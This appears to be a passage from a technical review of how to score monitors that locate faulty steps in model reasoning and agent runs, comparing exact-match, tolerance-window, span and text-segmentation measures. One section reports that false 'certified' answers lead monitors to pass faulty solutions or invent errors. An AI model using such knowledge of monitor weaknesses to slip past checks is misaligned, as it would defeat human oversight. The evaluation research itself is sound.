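The main measure of detection is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. It rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the hint and 0.796 with the certified answer. Exact localization is the share of the 107 faulty solutions in which a monitor named the labelled step. It rose only from 0.261 to 0.379 with the certified answer, and to 0.418 in the revised condition. It was lowest, at 0.196, when monitors read one step at a time.

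The answer rule explains why detection can improve so much. It flags all 83 wrong-answer solutions, misses the other 24 faulty ones and raises no false alarms. It does not locate any errors, yet its balanced accuracy is (83/107 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.888, higher than the average monitor achieved when given the answer.

The same rule would do about as well on PROCESSBENCH. Zheng and colleagues discarded the rare wrong-answer solutions in which annotators found no error, so every remaining solution with a wrong answer is faulty. Their counts imply that the rule would flag 1,700 of the 2,221 faulty solutions and none of the 1,179 sound ones. If it also placed every error at the best fixed early step for each problem set, its average F1 would be about 33, assuming errors come as early in the flagged solutions as in all faulty ones. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which was not given the answers, scored slightly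 lower, at 31.5.

If monitors use the certified answer mainly to check the solution's answer, it should help only where the solution's answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found this pattern. On wrong-answer solutions, the certified answer raised the share flagged by 0.299 on average. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning, the share changed by −0.083, with an interval from −0.196 to +0.030. This result gives no evidence of improvement, and the sample is too small to establish a decline. The people and models who made the labels also knew the reference answers, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in solutions with correct answers.

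A strong monitor may solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the one given, even when the correct answer is withheld, so its detection score can reflect skill at physics more than skill at checking an argument.

### Where the extra flags land

The table divides all verdicts on faulty solutions by where the monitor placed its flag. It pools the eight monitors, so the exact share with the certified answer differs slightly from the average above.

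| Outcome | Blind | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the labelled step | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| On the labelled step | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| After the labelled step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No flag or no step named | 38.3% | 16.5% |

When monitors were given the answer, they missed far fewer errors, but many more of their flags came too late. Yeadon and colleagues say this is consistent with monitors working backwards from the conclusion, though the study's design can't confirm it. Among verdicts that named a step, the share that named the right one rose only from 42% to 45%.

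They also computed a skill score against a baseline monitor that flags the same solutions but picks the step at random. The score rose from 0.199 to 0.306. Flagging more solutions still raises this score, because a missed solution counts as a failure of localization. If the share of right steps had stayed at 42%, the extra flags alone would have raised the score to about 0.28, so most of the gain comes from detection.

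Counting a flag within one step of the label as correct raised the monitors' localization but barely changed their skill score. In the blind condition, localization rose by 0.111 for the monitors and 0.136 for random placement, while the skill score went from 0.199 to 0.201. With the certified answer, the skill score went from 0.306 to 0.321. Monitors flag early steps more often than late ones, so a baseline that also favored early steps would be harder to beat than random placement, but Yeadon and colleagues did not test one.

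Unclear labels partly explain the low scores. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final labels all agreed on the step, exact localization was 0.382 blind and 0.632 with the certified answer. The errors in these solutions are probably more obvious than most, so these figures don't show the monitors' true accuracy on the whole set.

Failed agent runs are another test of whether knowing the correct answer helps, since the monitor already knows that the run failed. Zhang and colleagues found that it did not consistently help a monitor name the step where the run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports results for GPT-4o on five sets of runs. Giving the model the correct answer improved step-by-step prompting on all five, by 2 to 15 percentage points, but improved prompting with the whole log on only two. A model that has seen only the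 start of a run, as in step-by-step prompting, may have little besides the correct answer to check it against. On the smaller sets, differences of a few points are within the variation between test splits.

### Swapped answers

Yeadon and colleagues tested the answer's influence directly by keeping each solution fixed and changing only the answer labeled as correct in the prompt. They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its interface allowed only random sampling.

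For 82 faulty solutions with a wrong answer, monitors were told that this answer was correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 0.659 lower than when they were told the true answer, and 0.389 lower than in the blind condition. In 177 cases, a monitor in the blind condition had identified the exact step where the reasoning went wrong. Monitors passed 2 of these as sound when told the true answer and 98 when told the false one.

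The stronger monitors also flagged far fewer of these solutions when the false certificate agreed with the conclusion. Fable 5's rate fell from 83% when blind to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 84% to 27%.

The reverse swap used 50 sound solutions, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Certifying the wrong answer as correct raised the share flagged by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than the conclusion. A monitor may therefore invent both an error and its location when a wrong answer is certified as correct, so a plausible step number does not prove that it found a flaw there.

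Yeadon and colleagues point out that it isn't irrational to trust an answer described as certainly correct. Their experiment measures how much the certificate sways a verdict, not how well monitors work when certificates are reliable. The 50 sound solutions are a selected group, because each answers a question that another model failed. Fable 5 returned usable pairs of verdicts for only 38 of them, but leaving it out barely changed the averages. The errors were also ordinary mistakes that no model had tried to hide, so the results don't provide a figure for deliberate sabotage.

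False certificates also occur outside such experiments. Of the 99 exam questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically unsound. They corrected the answers they kept, but if a benchmark gives monitors an unchecked answer key, the monitors would get credit for accepting any faulty solution that reaches the same wrong answer.

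## Disagreement about the faulty step and credit for near misses

People who label the same trace often disagree about which step is faulty, so several benchmarks score exact matches but also give credit for naming a step close to the labelled one.

### How often annotators choose the same step

For PROCESSBENCH, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators, who named the earliest faulty step or said there was none. If their answers differed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and then a fifth, stopping once three people agreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. Annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers also showed them reference solutions.

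The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three annotators agreed.

| Problem set | Faulty solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement is higher on sound solutions partly because there is only one way to call a solution sound, while two people who both find an error can still name different steps. The table leaves out the discarded solutions, about 30% of the total. With those included, the first three annotators agreed on only about 46% of all solutions.

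AgentProcessBench seems to do much better. Two annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps, and Fan and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. Kappa corrects the observed agreement Aₒ for the agreement Aₑ expected by chance:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) ÷ (1 − Aₑ)

The two published figures imply that Aₑ is about 0.53, so chance alone would produce matching labels on roughly half the steps.

These figures measure agreement on each step, including many easy ones, so they can't be compared with those from PROCESSBENCH. Suppose one annotator of the coat problem thinks the error starts at step 5 and another thinks step 6. Under Fan and colleagues' propagation rule, the first marks steps 5 to 12 and the second marks steps 6 to 12. They agree on 11 of the 12 steps, or 92%, but under PROCESSBENCH they would count as disagreeing.

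In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators identify the earliest mistake responsible for each failed agent run. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 91.2% of the time on 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, and 66.7% of the time on 86 coding runs averaging 120 steps. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and allows more than two annotators, was 0.91 and 0.67 respectively. These values are close to the raw agreement because two people rarely pick the same step of a long run by chance.

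Qi and colleagues started with 110 coding runs and dropped the 24 on which no two annotators agreed. Including those runs lowers the pairwise agreement from 66.7% to about 52%. The annotators had also seen suggestions from three language models for each run, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. But no single model determined the final labels, since the models' suggestions matched them in 31% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the type of run.

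Agreement was lower when annotators had to mark every faulty step. In a pilot on 50 runs, kappa for this task was 0.538, and a step counted as faulty only if all three annotators marked it. A monitor's flag on a step that only two annotators marked would therefore count as a false alarm.

### What discarding disputed traces does to a benchmark

Removing disputed traces makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, which strengthens the case for scoring those traces by exact match. But it also excludes many of the traces that people find hardest to judge, so a monitor that does well on the rest may do worse in use, where ambiguous cases remain.

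Discarding can also exclude a whole kind of failure. *SearchAuditor* introduces SearchAuditBench, a benchmark of failed web-search runs. Annotators began with 1,674 runs and kept 1,243. One of the five reasons for dropping a run was that it contained several independent errors of similar weight, with no single step that established the failure. The coat problem has two independent errors, so it might be dropped for this reason.

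Settling disputes by discussion avoids this loss but hides the disagreement. For Who&When, each annotator was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Zhang and colleagues had the annotators discuss these cases until they all agreed, then published one step per run. A monitor therefore gets the same credit for identifying a step that everyone found obvious as for one that took a long argument to settle.

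### Agreement on whole stretches

When annotators mark stretches instead of single steps, they can disagree about how many there are and where each one begins and ends. Two measures designed for this have the form

agreement = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

where the expected disagreement is what similar stretches would produce if annotators placed them at random.

In its original form, Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing measures the disagreement between two overlapping stretches as the squared distance between their starts plus the squared distance between their ends. A stretch that lies entirely where the other annotator marked nothing adds its squared length. If one annotator of the coat problem marks steps 5 to 7 and another marks 6 to 7, the disagreement is 1. If the second annotator marks nothing, it is 3² = 9. Near misses between single steps get no credit, because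 two single steps overlap only if they are identical. Marking step 5 against step 6 produces a disagreement of 2, the same as step 5 against step 12.

Gamma, which Mathet and colleagues devised, first pairs up the annotators' stretches in the way that gives the lowest total cost. In terms of position alone, a pair costs

d = ( (distance between starts + distance between ends) ÷ (sum of the two lengths) )²

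and an unpaired stretch costs 1. Step 5 against step 6 costs 1 as a pair, compared with 2 if both stay unpaired, so being one step off costs half as much as a complete miss. Step 5 against step 7 would cost 4 as a pair, so gamma leaves them unpaired at a cost of 2.

Gamma therefore suits step labels better if annotators often place the error one step apart. PROCESSBENCH, AgentProcessBench and Qi and colleagues' benchmark report neither measure, and a single label per trace would not be enough to calculate either.

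An agreement measure that gives credit for near misses should also correct for near misses that happen by chance. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (Fournier and Inkpen, 2012), a paper on dividing text into topics, adapts kappa and related coefficients to penalize a slightly misplaced boundary less than a missed one. It makes the observed agreement more lenient but calculates chance agreement only from how often annotators place a boundary. If two annotators each placed boundaries at random in a tenth of the possible places, the coefficient would still be about 0.8, but a chance-corrected measure should be near zero.

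### A window of fixed width

The simplest way to credit near misses is to accept any answer within *w* steps of the label. If t* is the labelled step and t̂ is the monitor's answer, then

score(w) = share of traces with |t̂ − t*| ≤ w

Zhang and colleagues included this measure in Who&When "to account for slight deviations". *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a window of one step to test a method that traces an error back through a graph of the run's steps. On the short runs of Who&When, the method identified the exact step in 44.4% and came within one step in 56.9%. The paper's reported relative gains imply that the best baseline scores were 32.5% for the exact step and 54.0% within one step. SIRCA's lead therefore shrank from about 12 points to 3 when near misses counted.

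Counting a step next to the label as correct raised the baselines' accuracy by 22.4 points on average and SIRCA's by 12.4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the baselines tend to confuse the step that introduces an error with its neighbours. The figures support this only weakly. SIRCA had fewer misses to begin with, so it had less room to improve. The runs are also short, averaging fewer than nine steps, and in a nine-step run a wrong step chosen at random is next to the label about 22% of the time. The looser scoring turned 22% of SIRCA's misses and between 22% and 33% of the baselines' misses into hits, so when the baselines missed, they may have been no better than chance at picking a neighbouring step.

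A window can also change which model looks best. Jiang and colleagues ran SIRCA with five language models on the 58 long runs:

| Model used in SIRCA | Runs located exactly | Runs located within one step |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 16 | 23 |
| Grok-4.6 | 16 | 24 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 16 |

Kimi-K3 leads on exact match but trails two other models when answers one step off also count as correct. The models differ by only a few runs, so neither ranking is reliable.

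A wider window around the labeled step is much easier to hit by guessing. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentLocate, which fine-tunes a judge model on feedback from three copies of the same model, each prompted differently. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it named the exact step in 38.1% of the short test runs from Who&When, or 16 of what appear to be 42. It came within two steps in 28, or 67%, but in a nine-step run a random guess is within two steps of the label 48% of the time.

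In the same comparison, many predictions on the long runs missed by more than 30 steps, too far for any small window to count them as correct. Xia and colleagues also found that judges often attribute errors to agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. If a monitor's misses are mostly late, a window that extends equally in both directions describes them poorly.

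### A span that an annotator chooses

In each run, a SearchAuditBench annotator marks the critical step, which is the earliest decision that establishes the failure and that, if corrected, would leave the right answer attainable. The annotator also marks the smallest unbroken span of messages that includes this step and in which every decision is an acceptable answer to where the run went wrong. The guidelines allow a wider span only when the cause is truly ambiguous, as when an agent provisionally accepts a candidate answer and commits to it in the next step. The span excludes later steps that only repeat or expose the error. If no neighbouring decision is equally defensible, the span contains only the critical step.

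Two scores follow, where k* is the critical step, k̂ is the monitor's answer and the span runs from kₛ to kₑ:

strict = share of runs with k̂ = k*

loose = share of runs with kₛ ≤ k̂ ≤ kₑ

The table gives the results with GPT-5.5 as the underlying model. The first method, SearchAuditor, audits the run in three ways and has a final judge compare the three reports with the evidence. AgentRx checks the log for broken constraints, and the other three methods are the prompting strategies from Who&When.

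| Method | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| SearchAuditor | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Binary search | 39.0% | 51.3% |
| All-at-once | 38.3% | 51.9% |
| AgentRx | 36.9% | 51.0% |
| Step-by-step | 31.3% | 45.5% |

SearchAuditor also led on both scores with Gemini-3.1-Pro (36.1% and 48.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (39.9% and 54.8%). On a subset of 300 runs, replacing its two specialised audits with copies of the general one lowered the strict score from 49.0% to 46.0%. Replacing the final judge with a vote lowered it to 44.3%.

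Chance explains much less of the gain here than it does on the short runs of Who&When. The spans average 4.3 messages, but some of those are tool outputs, which cannot be the critical step, so a typical span contains only two or three possible answers. The median run has 43 messages, about half of which are decisions by the agent. Loose scoring would therefore raise the score of random guessing by perhaps five to ten points, while it raised the scores of the five methods by 12 to 14. Position still matters for the strict score, since a method that always named the final answer would be right in 16.9% of the runs.

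The width of the spans varies with the kind of error, which a fixed window cannot account for. Spans average 4.7 messages when the agent never searched for the decisive evidence but only 1.7 when it gave an unsupported answer, presumably because an omission is harder to locate.

Each span comes from a single annotator who had seen a language model's suggested error regions, so it records only how much ambiguity one person saw in the run. Nobody tested whether a second annotator would choose a step inside the span.

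### Credit that falls with distance

A window gives full credit at its edge and none one step further. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-MFA*, reduce credit gradually instead. Their benchmark contains 270 failed runs of agents that operate computer interfaces or act in simulated homes, and both the label R and the prediction P are ranges of steps. The score is

100 × max{ IoU(P, R), 2^−(d+1) × w }

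where d is the average distance between the two starts and the two ends, and w is the length of the shorter range divided by the length of the longer one. If the label is step 10, naming step 10 scores 100, step 11 scores 25 and step 12 scores 12.5. Naming the range from 10 to 11 scores 50.

This rule discourages hedging. If a monitor assigns steps 10 and 11 each a 50% chance of being the label, naming both guarantees 50 points, but naming only one averages (100 + 25) ÷ 2 = 62.5.

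The best of 15 combinations of model and tools, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the Codex harness, averaged 41.1. That average doesn't show how often it found the exact error. A monitor could score 40 by naming the exact step in 40% of runs and missing completely in the rest, or by naming the exact step in 20% and an adjacent step in the other 80%. The score also depends on run length. When the label is a single step, guessing one step at random averages about 16 points in an 11-step run, the median length for the simulated homes, and about 1 point in a 167-step run, the median for computer interfaces.

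Zhao and colleagues chose the factor of one half per step without deriving it from how far apart their annotators' labels were. The two annotators labelled each run independently, so the distances between their labels could show whether credit should fall more slowly or more quickly.

### Keeping every annotator's answer

A benchmark could avoid choosing a tolerance by keeping all the labels and giving a monitor that names step t̂ a score of p(t̂), the share of annotators who chose that step. Suppose six of ten annotators choose step 5 as the first false step of the coat problem, one chooses step 6 and three choose step 7. A monitor would then score 0.6 for naming step 5, 0.3 for step 7 and 0 for step 4.

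This approach also gives a human baseline. If one annotator's answer is scored against the whole distribution, the expected score is the sum of the squared shares, here 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.46. A monitor that always names the most popular step would score 0.6, the highest possible, and so beat a typical annotator. Fournier and Inkpen suggest a related test for text segmentation, which adds the automatic system to a group of human annotators and checks whether agreement within the group falls.

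Zheng and colleagues could have kept the solutions they discarded by recording the distribution of annotators' answers. Five answers split two, two and one would become shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. But three to five annotators per trace give only a rough estimate of the shares. A distribution can also mix mistakes with reasonable disagreement, since an annotator who misreads a step counts as much as one who reads it carefully.

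### The argument for tolerance

The case for giving credit near the label depends on three premises:

1. Careful annotators often choose steps that are a short distance apart.
2. These differences are not mistakes.
3. A monitor should not lose credit for an answer that a careful annotator might have given.

The first premise is plausible, but the agreement figures in this section don't establish it, because they record whether annotators chose the same step, not how far apart their choices were. Some of those choices must be far apart. For example, one reader of the coat problem might overlook the false percentage rule and choose the delivery mistake at step 10, five steps after the labeled one.

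For the second premise, Fournier and Inkpen argue that near misses in text segmentation reflect the difficulty of the task rather than annotator error. People often agree that the topic changes but not on exactly where. The analogy with reasoning is imperfect because a topic can change gradually, whereas in the coat problem step 4 is true and step 5 is false, so the first error has a definite location.

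Annotators may also disagree because they are looking for different steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares the earliest step at which a run went off course with the labelled decisive step in 88 runs from Who&When. It treats an earlier origin as compatible with the label, because the two steps are defined differently, and counts only a later origin as a real disagreement. When the origin is earlier, both annotators can be right, and the remedy is to tell monitors which step to look for. A tolerance window would hide the difference in definition and would not help when the two steps are far apart.

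The third premise is reasonable, but it doesn't justify a fixed window. It supports giving credit for steps that a careful annotator might choose, and adjacent steps are not always among them. In the coat problem, step 4 correctly calculates that 30 − 10 = 20 coats are left for the sale. It is next to the labeled step but has nothing to do with the percentage rule. A one-step window gives full credit for choosing step 4 and none for choosing step 7, where a reader might first notice that the sale price is wrong.

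Tolerance also makes guessing easier. Among the twelve steps, a random guess has a 1/12 chance of picking step 5 but a 3/12 chance of landing within one step of it. A monitor that is right 30% of the time under exact match has a skill score of 0.24 against random choice. With the one-step window, it would need to be within one step 43% of the time for the same score. This is why one-step tolerance raised accuracy in the physics study but barely changed the chance-corrected score.

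The next table applies the five rules to the first step that each monitor flags. The span covers steps 5 to 7, which assumes that an annotator accepts any step in the first faulty stretch. SearchAuditBench's guidelines would probably limit it to step 5. The distance rule is Zhao and colleagues' formula divided by 100. The last row uses the ten imaginary annotators.

| Rule | A (names 5) | B (names 6) | C (names 5) | D (names 4) | Random step |
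|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Within one step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Within the span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Credit by distance | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Share of annotators | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.08 |

B points to the sentence that defends the false rule, while D points to a correct subtraction, but three of the scoring methods treat them alike. Exact match gives both no credit, the one-step window gives both full credit, and credit by distance gives both the same score. The span separates them, and it is no easier to hit by guessing than the window because both accept three of the twelve steps.

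## Measures of boundary placement from text segmentation

Text segmentation researchers dealt with near misses long before anyone scored reasoning monitors. *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation* (Pevzner and Hearst, 2002) gives the example of a 21-paragraph magazine article on the search for life in space, in which paragraphs 4 and 5 introduce the moon and paragraph 6 starts a new subtopic. A segmenter (a program that places topic boundaries) might put the boundary after paragraph 4 instead of paragraph 5. That boundary is only one paragraph off, but precision and recall over exact boundaries give it no more credit than a boundary after paragraph 10.

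Different people also mark the same boundary in slightly different places. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (Ghinassi, Newell and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason the field developed its own measures. Most of those measures compare only boundary positions, which is a problem when the segments are stretches of faulty and sound reasoning, because the measures ignore which segments are labeled faulty.

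### Sliding windows

In 1997, Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty, in *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models*, proposed a measure based on pairs of sentences. It asks how often a segmenter is right about whether two sentences belong together. A simpler version from 1999, called Pk, compares only sentences that are k apart:

Pk = (positions i where the segmenter and the reference disagree on whether units i and i + k are in the same segment) ÷ (N − k)

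N is the number of units, such as sentences, and k is usually half the average length of a reference segment. A perfect segmentation scores 0. Alemi and Ginsparg (2015) point out in *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* that trivial strategies, such as placing no boundaries or placing them at random, tend to score around 0.5.

Missing a boundary completely adds k disagreements if the segments on both sides are long enough. Misplacing it by a short distance e adds 2e disagreements, so a small misplacement adds fewer than a miss.

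Pevzner and Hearst found several faults in Pk. The penalty for a spurious boundary averages about k/2, half the penalty for a missed one. Pk also doesn't count how many boundaries lie between the two units, so it can fail to detect an extra boundary close to a real one. Moving a boundary by e adds a penalty of 2e, but keeping the right boundary and adding a false one at that distance adds only e, although Pevzner and Hearst consider the second mistake worse.

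Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts boundaries:

WindowDiff = (positions i where r(i) ≠ h(i)) ÷ (N − k)

Here r(i) and h(i) are the numbers of boundaries between units i and i + k in the reference and in the segmenter's output. Pevzner and Hearst tested both measures on simulated texts of 1,000 segments averaging 25 units. When they deleted half the boundaries, both measures were 0.245. When they added a spurious boundary to half the segments, Pk fell to 0.128 while WindowDiff stayed at 0.240.

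Pevzner and Hearst acknowledge that WindowDiff penalizes every isolated spurious boundary equally, however close it is to a real one. It also penalizes errors near the ends of a text less, because fewer windows cover them, though Fournier and Inkpen report that adding k extra units at each end corrects this. They also showed that with a large window, a few errors can produce the worst possible score. In a text of 100 units with a window of 25, seven evenly spaced spurious boundaries were enough.

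### Counting edits

Fournier and Inkpen avoided windows by counting the edits that turn one segmentation into the other. Adding or deleting a boundary is one edit, and so is moving it to an adjacent position. Their segmentation similarity is

S = 1 − edits ÷ possible boundary positions

A near miss counts as one edit instead of the two needed to delete a boundary and add another. Neither segmentation has to serve as the reference, so S can also compare two annotators. But most positions have no boundary in either segmentation, so dividing the edit count by the total number of positions pushes S towards 1.

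Fournier (2013), in *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance*, corrected this by dividing only by the boundaries that at least one side placed, after pairing up matches and near misses:

boundary similarity = 1 − (full misses + near-miss penalties) ÷ (matches + near misses + full misses)

A full miss is a boundary that only one side placed. In Fournier's worked examples, the penalty for being one position off is 0.5. (The printed formula would make it 1, which would leave a near miss with no credit.)

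Fournier illustrated the difference with eleven lines of Coleridge's *Kubla Khan*. The reference segmentation has boundaries after lines 2 and 5. The table shows 1 − WindowDiff, so higher is better in every column.

| Segmenter's mistake | Segmentation similarity | Boundary similarity | 1 − WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses one boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Places one boundary a line early | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
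| Adds one boundary | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Adds a cluster of boundaries | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Only boundary similarity separates the first three mistakes. It also ranked segmenters differently from WindowDiff on a real text, the novel *The Moonstone*. WindowDiff placed three automatic segmenters between a random segmenter and a human, as one would expect. Boundary similarity gave one of the three, MinCut, a score of 0.247, below the random segmenter's 0.264. MinCut found too few of the real boundaries, a fault that Fournier says WindowDiff tends to penalize too lightly.

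Boundary similarity still requires users to decide how far apart two boundaries can be and count as a near miss, and Fournier calls the choice of penalty scale arbitrary. Few researchers have adopted the measure. In a sample of work published since 2020, Ghinassi and colleagues found Pk in 15 papers, F1 in 11, WindowDiff in five and boundary similarity in three.

### Boundary F1 with a tolerance

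A simpler approach keeps precision and recall but accepts a boundary that is close enough to a real one. *ProcVLM* (2026) does this for a model that divides recordings of robot tasks into actions. A predicted boundary can match a reference boundary if the two are within 5% of the recording's length, and each boundary can match only once. The one-match rule stops a segmenter from earning credit several times by crowding predictions around one boundary. If m boundaries match, the score is

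boundary F1 = 2m ÷ (boundaries predicted + boundaries in the reference)

The formula makes the tolerance explicit, but has the same sharp cut-off as the fixed window in the previous section. *When F1 Fails* (2025), a paper on dividing conversations into topics, found that the number of boundaries can affect a tolerant F1 more than the quality of their placement does. It recommends reporting how densely the segmenter places boundaries alongside the score.

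### From flags to boundaries

We can apply these measures to a monitor by treating each change between a flagged and an unflagged step as a boundary. *GPT-Calls* (2023) did something similar with recorded calls. It scored one topic at a time, such as pricing, by treating the rest of the call as background and computing Pk and WindowDiff on this two-way division.

In the coat problem, the reference labels mark steps 5, 6, 7 and 10 as faulty, which puts boundaries after steps 4, 7, 9 and 10. Monitor A flags only step 5, so its boundaries come after steps 4 and 5. Monitor D flags steps 4 to 12 and has just one boundary, after step 3, because the end of the solution doesn't count. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020) also leaves out the final boundary, since every segmenter would get it right.

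With a window of 2, WindowDiff makes ten comparisons. Monitor A's boundary count differs from the reference in seven of them, so the monitor scores 0.7. The table gives the results for all four monitors and two extreme ones. The edit-based measures and the last column allow near misses of one position.

| Monitor | Pk (lower is better) | WindowDiff (lower is better) | Segmentation similarity | Boundary similarity | Boundary F1, exact | Boundary F1, within one |
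|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Flags nothing | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags exactly the wrong steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

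Monitor C scores best of the four on every measure, which is reasonable. Skipping step 6 barely affects C's Pk, because the two extra boundaries around that step fall close to real ones. Monitor B gets credit for a near miss, which it did not get under exact match. But the last two rows show that these scores can't be relied on to rank monitors.

### Silence can score as well as a correct flag

Monitor A identifies the first error exactly, but its WindowDiff is 0.7, the same as that of a monitor that flags nothing. The two also have the same segmentation similarity. Monitor A correctly places a boundary after step 4, but it stops flagging after step 5, two steps before the faulty stretch ends. This creates a false boundary, and the penalty for it cancels the credit for the correct one.

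The tie with A depends partly on the window:

| Window | A | B | C | D | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

A window of 3 correctly ranks the silent monitor last, but the usual rule, half the average segment length, gives a smaller window. The reference's five segments average 2.4 steps, and half of that is 1.2. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1, which allows no credit for near misses, while rounding up gives 2. Fournier notes that the usual definition doesn't specify how to round. Alemi and Ginsparg subtract 1 after rounding, which gives a window of 0 here and a perfect score for every monitor.

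Even with a well-chosen window, the scoring can favor leaving boundaries out. A missed boundary usually adds a penalty of k, and one misplaced by a distance e adds 2e, so a boundary placed more than half a window from the right position is penalized more than a missing one.

This happens with real data too. *Beyond Sub-Gaussian Detector Scores* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for finding where a text switches between human and AI authorship. On documents from real co-writing sessions, placing no boundaries at all gave a WindowDiff of 0.489, while the best of eight methods scored 0.487. Across all five groups of documents, one of the paper's new methods improved the average WindowDiff from an older method's 0.407 to 0.336, but its boundary F1 was less than half the older method's, at 0.129 against 0.287. In four of the groups, the new method placed no boundary in more than 80%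 of the documents.

Boundary similarity and boundary F1 avoid this problem on faulty traces because a monitor that places no boundaries has no matches and scores zero. But when a monitor correctly flags nothing on a sound trace, both formulas become zero divided by zero, so the scorer needs a separate rule for that case.

### Boundaries do not say which side is faulty

The last monitor in the table flags steps 1 to 4, 8, 9, 11 and 12, the eight steps that the reference leaves unmarked. Every change between flagged and unflagged falls in the right place, so all six measures give a perfect score. This can't happen in topic segmentation, because topic boundaries don't separate correct text from incorrect text. A monitor that flags all twelve steps also scores the same as one that flags none, since neither produces any boundaries, and on a sound trace it gets a perfect WindowDiff.

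One possible fix is to add sound, unflagged steps at both ends, as in the correction for end effects. The inverted monitor then has two false boundaries, one before step 1 and one after step 12. With two added steps at each end and a window of 2, its WindowDiff rises only to 0.29, still better than monitor A's 0.50 and B's 0.36, because the boundaries in the middle of the trace match.

A better fix is to label each boundary as the start or end of a flagged stretch and match only boundaries of the same type. Boundary similarity already allows for several types. With this change, the inverted monitor's exact boundary F1 falls from 1 to 0. But with a tolerance of one position it is still 0.50, higher than A's 0.33 or D's 0.40. The delivery slip occupies only step 10, so a start placed where its end should be is one position off and still counts as a near miss.

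A third option is to check the labels as well. In *Problem-Oriented Segmentation and Retrieval*, Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues (2024) divided tutoring sessions by the mathematics problem under discussion, and counted a line of the transcript as correct only if its segment had the right problem attached. With two labels, faulty and sound, this becomes the share of steps that the monitor labels correctly. The inverted monitor scores 0 and the silent one 0.67, but near misses now get credit only for the steps that match.

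### Few errors leave few boundaries

A topic segmenter may have to find dozens of boundaries in a long text, but a reasoning trace often contains a single error. PRMBench's cases average about two faulty steps, which usually means two to four boundaries. With so few boundaries, misplacing one can change the score a great deal.

Labels that stop at the first error leave even less to measure. Suppose we count every step from the first error onwards as faulty, and every step from the monitor's first flag onwards as flagged. There is then at most one boundary on each side. Away from the ends of the trace, the score is

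WindowDiff = 2 × min(e, k) ÷ (N − k)

where e is the distance between the named step and the labelled one. The result is just a penalty that grows with distance up to a limit, much like the distance-based credit in the previous section.

Even that pattern fails near the ends. In the coat problem, the first error is at step 5, the average segment has six steps and the window is 3. Naming step 6 scores 0.22, step 7 scores 0.44 and step 8 scores 0.67, where lower is better. Yet naming step 12 scores only 0.44, because a single window covers the boundary before the last step. Flagging nothing scores 0.33, which is better than naming step 7, the exposure point. Reporting the distance itself is a better way to give credit for near misses on such labels.

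### What these measures can still do

No published work appears to have used Pk, WindowDiff or either of Fournier's measures to score where reasoning errors occur. Wang and colleagues report only exact-match scores on the first error for PRO, which checks each step in two directions, even though they study the gap between where an error starts and where it shows.

Boundary measures are suited to scoring how well a program divides a trace into steps, rather than how well it locates an error. A step boundary doesn't separate correct reasoning from faulty reasoning, and most long traces have many boundaries. *AgentPProf* (2026) tested segmentation on 405 logs of coding agents, in which people had marked 2,948 stages of work. Its best method had an exact boundary F1 of 0.480, but scored 0.764 on a measure of whether it grouped related actions together. Some of its boundaries may have been only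 slightly off, but exact F1 doesn't measure how many.

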